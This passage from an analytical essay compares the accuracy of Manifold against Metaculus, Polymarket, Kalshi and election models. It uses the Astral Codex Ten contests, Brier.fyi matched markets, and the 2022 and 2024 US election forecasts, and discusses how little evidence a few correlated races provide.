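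The selection of questions also favoured Metaculus. The person running the bot chose them by personal preference, mainly on Ukraine and topics of interest to effective altruists, and all of them were already on Metaculus, where they had many more forecasters. According to one commenter, some of the Manifold markets probably had fewer than ten trades and were obviously mispriced. Manifold's defenders reasonably object that the comparison is weak evidence about the site's accuracy in later years, when it was larger. It is still good evidence that a Manifold copy of a Metaculus question could be very inaccurate when few people traded on it.

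The employee said that an ambitious Manifold user could write a bot to trade on Metaculus's forecasts. In Rasooly and Rozzi's later experiment, prices recovered faster on questions that were also on Metaculus, so some traders may have done something similar.

### The Astral Codex Ten contests

Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, runs an annual forecasting contest in which everyone answers the same questions. The first two contests gave conflicting evidence about Manifold's accuracy.

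For the 2022 contest, Astral Codex Ten (2023) compared 508 people with prediction markets on 61 questions, using a log score. The markets beat 506 of them, placing at the 99.5th percentile. The average of all the participants' forecasts reached the 84th percentile, and the average of 12 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, reached the 97th. Most of the market prices came from Manifold markets with fewer than ten traders. However, participants could research each question for no more than five minutes, while traders had no time limit. The statisticians who scored the contest thought the most likely explanation for the markets' success was that people only bet on questions they know something about.

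The 2023 contest had about 3,300 entrants in its main round, and Manifold opened a market on each of the 50 questions. The markets averaged about 150 traders, and each had at least 80. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) put Manifold at the 89th percentile, the participants' average at the 95th and Metaculus at the 99.5th. Alexander noted that Manifold did worse than the median forecast of 150 randomly chosen participants would have, and said that the market mechanism seemed to be "subtracting value".

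Manifold's supporters say the site was still small at the start of 2023 and that many of its best traders hadn't joined or didn't have enough mana to move prices. That may be true, but Manifold was even smaller in 2022, when it did much better. With only 50 or 60 questions, a few surprises can change a platform's rank, so neither result is strong evidence on its own.

The timing of the 2023 contest also suited Metaculus, because Alexander used forecasts from January and February on questions about the whole year, and Manifold's prices are least informative when a long question has just opened. He described Metaculus's forecast as weighted by past performance, which suggests it was the Metaculus Prediction. Forecasters couldn't see that figure while a question was open, so the contest doesn't show how well they would have done by reading the Community Prediction instead.

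Before the 2024 results, traders on Manifold gave their own site an 18% chance of beating Metaculus. In Astral Codex Ten's *Try The 2025 ACX/Metaculus Forecasting Contest* (2025), Alexander said that Metaculus had asked to delay announcing the winners because of unspecified complications. He had also hoped to test Polymarket, which he thought usually did worse than Metaculus, but never managed to arrange it.

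### Brier.fyi and the missing Polymarket test

The hobbyist behind Calibration City, known as wasabipesto, was reluctant to publish an overall score for each platform because the platforms' questions differ so much. On the project's funding page, *Calibration City*, wasabipesto describes its successor, Brier.fyi, which scores matched markets from Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket.

wasabipesto matches the markets by hand. According to the project's documentation, wasabipesto's *themis* (2023), two markets count as equivalent if the differences in their rules would change the probability by no more than one percentage point. wasabipesto usually starts with a market that has high volume, many traders or a long life, and then looks for the main equivalent on each other site. This makes for a fairer comparison, but the results mostly describe prominent questions and not Manifold's long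 tail of small ones.

By mid-2025, Brier.fyi had linked 931 markets. Each question needs at least two markets, so these covered at most 465 questions. Kalshi was ahead overall by a few percent, which is too small a lead to mean much. No platform was best on every topic. Kalshi and Polymarket did well on sport, and Metaculus did best on science.

Manifold's co-founder Austin Chen commented on the funding page that he was "slightly peeved" by Manifold's low ranking. Chen, who gave the project $5,100, hoped the result would push the Manifold team to find out why and to show users which markets were less trustworthy. The project had also received $3,500 from the Manifold Community Fund, so wasabipesto seems unlikely to be biased against Manifold.

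Manifold has still not been tested directly against Polymarket. The undergraduate mentioned earlier opened the 2025 Manifold question on whether their thesis would find Polymarket significantly more accurate. They planned to compare log scores on at least 150 pairs of markets with identical rules. If the sites were equally accurate, each difference in score would be as likely to favour one as the other. The student therefore planned to randomly reverse the signs of the differences 10,000 times and check whether Polymarket's real lead was bigger than 95% of the random ones.

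The student expected to finish within three months but doesn't seem to have published a result. Traders have put Polymarket's chances of passing the test at around 50%. Even if Polymarket failed, the sites might still differ in accuracy. In one commenter's simulations, where Polymarket was more accurate, the test detected the difference only about half the time.

The student posted a chart of about 100 pairs of markets, in which some Manifold prices were near zero where Polymarket's were high. Some of the mismatch came from accidentally pairing a market on the Federal Reserve's November 2024 meeting with one on its November 2023 meeting. After the student corrected the pairs, the clearest remaining gaps were on Manifold markets that had received little attention and stayed mispriced for a while, including one on how many of SpaceX's Starship launches would reach space in 2024.

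Even matched markets can resolve differently. One commenter cited a question on whether Donald Trump would create a national Bitcoin reserve in his first 100 days. Manifold's traders thought the answer was already YES, but Polymarket's price was 10%, which the commenter blamed on manipulation of Polymarket's resolution process. The student decided to exclude markets with clearly manipulated resolutions. This gives a cleaner test of forecasting, but it also removes cases in which Polymarket's price would have misled a reader who trusted it.

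Another project, described on the funding site Manifund, collected 43 questions shared by Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket and calculated time-weighted scores for each pair of platforms. Its organisers had fixed several errors in the data and expected to find more, so they held back the results.

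## Election forecasts compared: the 2022 midterms, 2024 and 2026

Elections are the easiest events for comparing forecasting platforms, because the big sites cover the same races and the results don't depend on the judgment of whoever wrote the question.

For the 2022 US midterms, firstsigma, one of Manifold's largest traders, picked ten questions and listed them on Manifold before scoring anyone. They covered control of the Senate and the House, the Senate races in Arizona, Georgia, Nevada, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and the governor's races in Pennsylvania and Texas. firstsigma scored forecasts from the day before the vote using a rescaled log score, 10 × (1 + log₂ *p*), where *p* is the probability given to what happened. A forecast that gave the actual outcome 100% earns 10, while 70% earns 4.9, 50% earns 0 and 30% earns −7.4.

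Metaculus scored highest, followed by FiveThirtyEight, Good Judgment Open, Manifold, Polymarket and PredictIt. Manifold's score was close to the average. Metaculus was ranked by its Metaculus Prediction. Its Community Prediction did much worse, scoring about the same as Good Judgment Open, another site that combines its users' forecasts.

*Loss for Prediction Markets in the Election*, by Arpit Gupta of the blog arpitrage, used Brier scores and got a slightly different order. Metaculus was again well ahead, but Manifold did a little better than FiveThirtyEight. Seven of Gupta's nine questions were also on firstsigma's list. Gupta added the Senate races in New Hampshire and North Carolina, and left out the House and the two governor's races. Manifold and FiveThirtyEight were so close that the change in questions was probably enough to reverse their order, though the different scoring rules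 may have contributed.

Manifold's *Track Record and Accuracy* page says the site "outperformed real money prediction markets and was almost as accurate as" FiveThirtyEight, which fairly summarizes firstsigma's result. In its FAQ, Manifold goes a little further and calls its performance "in line with" FiveThirtyEight's. Neither page mentions that Metaculus beat both Manifold and FiveThirtyEight.

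Other writers have cited firstsigma's ranking many times. Johnson's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* used it to argue that election markets contain too much badly informed money, and Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024) used it to argue that markets are no better than other good forecasts. These articles all rely on the same ten questions, so they don't confirm one another.

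### The Senate question

firstsigma used one question, control of the Senate, to estimate how much the results should change anyone's mind. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that each platform is equally likely to have the right probabilities. Under Bayes' rule, the reader should multiply each platform's credibility by the probability it gave to what happened, divided by the average probability across the platforms. Democrats kept the Senate, and the average forecast had given them a chance of about 39%.

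| Forecast | Chance of a Democratic Senate | Change in credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus Prediction | 54% | × 1.39 |
| Manifold | 42% | × 1.08 |
| FiveThirtyEight | about 42% | × 1.07 |
| Metaculus Community Prediction | 40% | × 1.03 |
| Polymarket | about 34% | × 0.87 |
| PredictIt | about 29% | × 0.76 |
| Salem tournament | 26% | × 0.67 |

(The percentages for FiveThirtyEight, Polymarket and PredictIt follow from firstsigma's factors, and the factors for the Community Prediction and the Salem tournament follow from their percentages.)

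These are small changes. A reader who gave Manifold a 20% chance of being the best forecaster would raise that to about 22%, and one who gave Metaculus 20% would raise it to about 28%.

Every forecast in the table except the Metaculus Prediction made the Republicans favourites. While the question was open, Metaculus's users saw only the Community Prediction, which was slightly worse than Manifold's price. The Community Prediction also did poorly over a longer period, earning a baseline score of −5 on Metaculus's question *Which parties will control US congress following the 2022 midterm elections?* A forecast that treats every outcome as equally likely scores zero.

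### How one trader helped Manifold

In 2020, polls overstated support for Democrats, and in 2022 the markets expected them to do so again. They didn't, so forecasts that stayed close to the polls did best. FiveThirtyEight's model stayed close because its designers thought polling errors were hard to predict from one election to the next, and because pollsters had already tried to fix the problems from 2020.

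firstsigma looked through the trades on Manifold's election markets and found that most of the mana followed one of two simple strategies. Some traders bet towards FiveThirtyEight's forecast, and others bet towards the prices on Polymarket and PredictIt. Most of Manifold's prices therefore ended up somewhere in between. firstsigma's own large bets on the Democrats followed FiveThirtyEight, so they pulled Manifold's Senate price towards the model's and improved Manifold's score.

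Manifold had been close to FiveThirtyEight for weeks. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 10/17/22* (2022) reported that in mid-October FiveThirtyEight gave Republicans a 34% chance of taking the Senate, while Manifold was 5 points higher and PredictIt 17 points higher. By the day before the election, Manifold's price had risen to 58%, and FiveThirtyEight's forecast was almost the same.

A single trader couldn't have done this on PredictIt, which limited how much each person could bet. In Andrew Gelman's *How good are election prediction markets?*, David Rothschild, who studies prediction markets, explained that such a limit stops very confident traders from correcting a biased price, so the price stays closer to the average user's opinion. He also noted that right-wing users dominated PredictIt's comments. Manifold had no such limit to keep one trader's opinion from moving the price, and in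 2022 that trader's opinion happened to be good.

The Salem tournament, which ran on Manifold's software with a different but overlapping group of traders, shows how easily Manifold's result could have gone the other way. Hanania (2022), who helped run the tournament, reported in *2022 midterm predictions* that its odds of a Republican Senate were 60% on 31 October. By the day before the vote they had risen to 74%, the highest of any forecast firstsigma compared, and the tournament finished last. firstsigma attributed the difference mainly to who was trading and which way a few large traders leaned.

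Scott Alexander was more optimistic about what Manifold's result meant, writing in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 1/29/24* (2024) that it would be a big deal if Manifold could forecast any topic almost as well as Nate Silver, FiveThirtyEight's founder, forecasts elections. A commenter objected that Manifold is good at elections because its traders defer to election models, and firstsigma's study of the trades supports this. Most Manifold questions have no public statistical model for traders to copy, so a good score on elections is weak evidence of the site's accuracy on other topics.

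### Why ten races count as about one

The results of different races are highly correlated. If polls understate support for Democrats in Arizona, they will probably understate it in Nevada and Georgia too. A platform that gives Democrats slightly higher odds than its rivals do in every state will then beat them in all three, although it has made only one good guess.

Suppose one forecaster gives the Democrats 60% in each of ten close races, another gives them 40%, and the Democrats win all ten. Each race favours the first forecaster by a factor of 60/40, or 1.5. If the races were independent, all ten together would favour the first by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, which would be strong evidence. If a single national swing decided all ten, the combined factor would still be only 1.5.

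Real elections fall between these extremes, but firstsigma thinks they are much closer to the second and treats each election as roughly one observation. Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, says the same. The economist Rajiv Sethi told Gelman that, apart from Pennsylvania, the markets hadn't done badly in 2022 and had mostly been unlucky.

firstsigma's very rough estimate is that the same kind of result would have to occur 10 to 50 times before the differences between platforms became statistically significant. FiveThirtyEight had covered only eight election cycles at the time. We can get similar numbers by asking how many results in a row would add up to odds of 20 to 1. It would take about nine like Metaculus's, because 1.39 multiplied by itself nine times is about 19, and 39 like Manifold's.

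Even this is optimistic, because the better forecast won't score better in every election. If the Democrats' true chance were 54%, they would still lose 46% of the time, and each loss would make a forecast of 42% look better than one of 54%. On average, it would take about 100 elections for the evidence to favour the correct forecast by 20 to 1. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood find that, even in the best case, it will take decades to learn whether probabilistic forecasts of presidential elections beat uninformed pundits who guess at random.

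### The 2024 presidential election

In 2024 Polymarket's forecast was better than Manifold's, the reverse of 2022. Just before the vote, Polymarket and the other real-money markets gave Donald Trump, who won, about a 60% chance, while Manifold, Metaculus and Nate Silver's model gave him about 50%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced*.

The same calculation favours Polymarket over Manifold by a factor of 60/50, or 1.2. Alexander lowered his confidence that Metaculus was more accurate than Polymarket on the election from 90% to 88%. The election also isn't a clean test of play money, because Manifold had introduced its cash-prize markets two months earlier.

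Ben Shindel, a Manifold user, tried to collect more evidence than a single day's price. Shindel opened a Manifold question on whether the site would be more accurate than Polymarket, promised not to bet on it, and planned to compare prices on several dates before the election. The comparison would cover the presidency, Congress, the swing states, and less partisan questions such as whether Joe Biden would drop out and whom each candidate would choose as a running mate. When prices fluctuated, Shindel estimated a 24-hour average by eye.

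After the election, Shindel said the question was increasingly likely to resolve in Polymarket's favour. Manifold's forecasts looked good, but Polymarket had given Trump higher odds in nearly every swing state and Republicans higher odds in the Senate races. This was an interim finding, as Shindel hadn't finished the scoring by December 2024.

firstsigma had warned Shindel that the comparison would largely be a coin flip on whether the country moved left or right. On another Manifold question, about forecasts of which states Trump would win, firstsigma put the result at about 80% chance and 20% skill.

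The final forecasts on Metaculus' *Will the Republican nominee for President in 2024 win these battleground states?* show how much a national lean can matter:

| State (Trump won all seven) | Metaculus's chance of a Trump win | Brier score | Brier score with ten points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 60% | 0.160 | 0.090 |
| North Carolina | 58% | 0.176 | 0.102 |
| Georgia | 56% | 0.194 | 0.116 |
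| Nevada | 50% | 0.250 | 0.160 |
| Pennsylvania | 47.5% | 0.276 | 0.181 |
| Wisconsin | 41% | 0.348 | 0.240 |
| Michigan | 38.5% | 0.378 | 0.265 |

The average Brier score for these seven Metaculus forecasts is 0.255, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time. Adding ten points to Trump's chances in every state, which requires no knowledge of any particular state, would have improved the score to 0.165. If Kamala Harris had won all seven states, the adjusted forecasts would have scored 0.368 and the original ones 0.257.

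The choice of states also affects the Brier score. Metaculus's page covered 16 other, safer contests, including Texas and New York, and the favourite won all of them. Including them lowers Metaculus's score from 0.255 to 0.079. A very low score for a presidential election may therefore mean only that it includes many safe states.

### The trader who moved Polymarket

One trader had a large effect on Polymarket's price in 2024, as firstsigma had on Manifold's in 2022. Until early October, Polymarket usually gave Trump about 4 points more than Metaculus did. Then a French trader known as Theo began betting on Trump, eventually staking an estimated $30 million to $75 million, and the gap peaked at 13 points. Astral Codex Ten estimates that Polymarket would have given Trump about a 54% chance without Theo.

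Alexander argues that Polymarket's 60% was therefore mostly one man's opinion. If Theo had bet half as much, the price would have been lower, but Trump's real chance of winning would have been the same. Other traders could in theory have bet against Theo until the price came back down, but Alexander thinks too few were able to. Americans needed cryptocurrency and a way around Polymarket's ban on US users, and it would have taken at least 15,000 people risking $2,000 each to match Theo's stake.

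Bayesian Investor's *markets and the election* (2024) disagrees, arguing that traders on other real-money sites had enough money to offset most of Theo's bets if they had good reasons to think Theo was wrong. Interactive Brokers, a US brokerage, reported handling $560 million in election contracts, and Kalshi seems to have had a little under $400 million. Bayesian Investor, who also trades on Manifold, saw little reason to think that Theo was more biased than the forecasters at 50%. On this view, the best measure of how far Theo distorted Polymarket is the gap between its price and those of other real-money markets, rather than its gap with Metaculus.

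The disagreement is about whether the other real-money markets were independent of Polymarket. Alexander thinks they were probably following it, because traders were profiting from price differences between the sites. If so, their agreement with Polymarket is weak evidence that Theo was right. We can't settle this from Trump's victory, because an event with a true chance of 50% or 54% still happens about half the time.

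### Testing forecasts by betting on them

The usual way to score a forecast over several months is to average its daily Brier scores. Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds* that this average can reward a bad model, even though daily scoring seems to provide much more evidence than scoring the forecast once.

Suppose a race is a toss-up for 100 days. A good model gives each party a 50% chance throughout. A flawed model raises its estimate too far after one party's convention, giving that party a 70% chance for 50 days before predictably returning to 50%. If the party wins, the flawed model's average score is 0.17 and the good model's is 0.25. If the party loses, the flawed model scores 0.37 and the good model still scores 0.25. Over many such elections the flawed model would score worse on average, but in a single election it has an even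 chance of scoring better.

Sethi and colleagues instead imagine a trader who believes a model's forecasts and bets on them in the market. In the example, if the market price stays at 50 cents, the trader buys shares when the flawed model's forecast jumps and sells them at the same price when it falls back, so the trader makes no money from the model's mistake, whoever wins.

They applied this test to the forecasts of FiveThirtyEight, the *Economist* and Nate Silver's Silver Bulletin, using Polymarket prices from early August 2024 to election day. The test covered the presidency, the popular vote, 15 states, 11 Senate races and 13 House races. None of the models beat the market on the presidency, but some beat it convincingly in less prominent races. A trader's profit depends on how much risk they are willing to take, but the ranking of the models stayed the same across a wide range of attitudes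 to risk.

The test avoids rewarding predictable reversals, but it still depends on how one election turns out. In a comment on Gelman's *How good are election prediction markets?*, Sethi described a similar test for 2020. A trader who believed the *Economist*'s model would have made 16%, but would have lost 7% if Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin, the three closest states, had gone the other way. In a blog post also titled *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Gelman, who helped build the *Economist*'s model, called the 2024 results "a sample of size 1" and said that a different modelling choice would probably have improved the *Economist*'s result.

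Sethi and colleagues didn't test Manifold. Neither did *The Accuracy and Efficiency of $2.4 Billion in the 2024 Presidential Election*, which analyses more than 2,500 political markets on the Iowa Electronic Markets, Kalshi, PredictIt and Polymarket.

The prices already given allow a much simpler version of the test, in which a trader believes Manifold's price on the eve of each election and bets on Polymarket. The trader follows the Kelly rule, which sets each stake to make their money grow as fast as possible in the long run. In 2022 they would have put about 12% of their money on a Democratic Senate at 34 cents a share and ended up about 24% richer. In 2024 they would have put 17% on Harris at 40 cents and lost that stake. After both elections they would be about 3% ahead, before fees.

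On the main question in each election, Manifold's win in 2022 and Polymarket's in 2024 almost cancel out. The November 2026 midterms add roughly one more observation, however many races are scored. If one party does better than expected across the country, platforms that gave it better odds will tend to score well on most races, as the platforms that gave Democrats the best odds did in 2022, even if their forecasters knew no more than anyone else.
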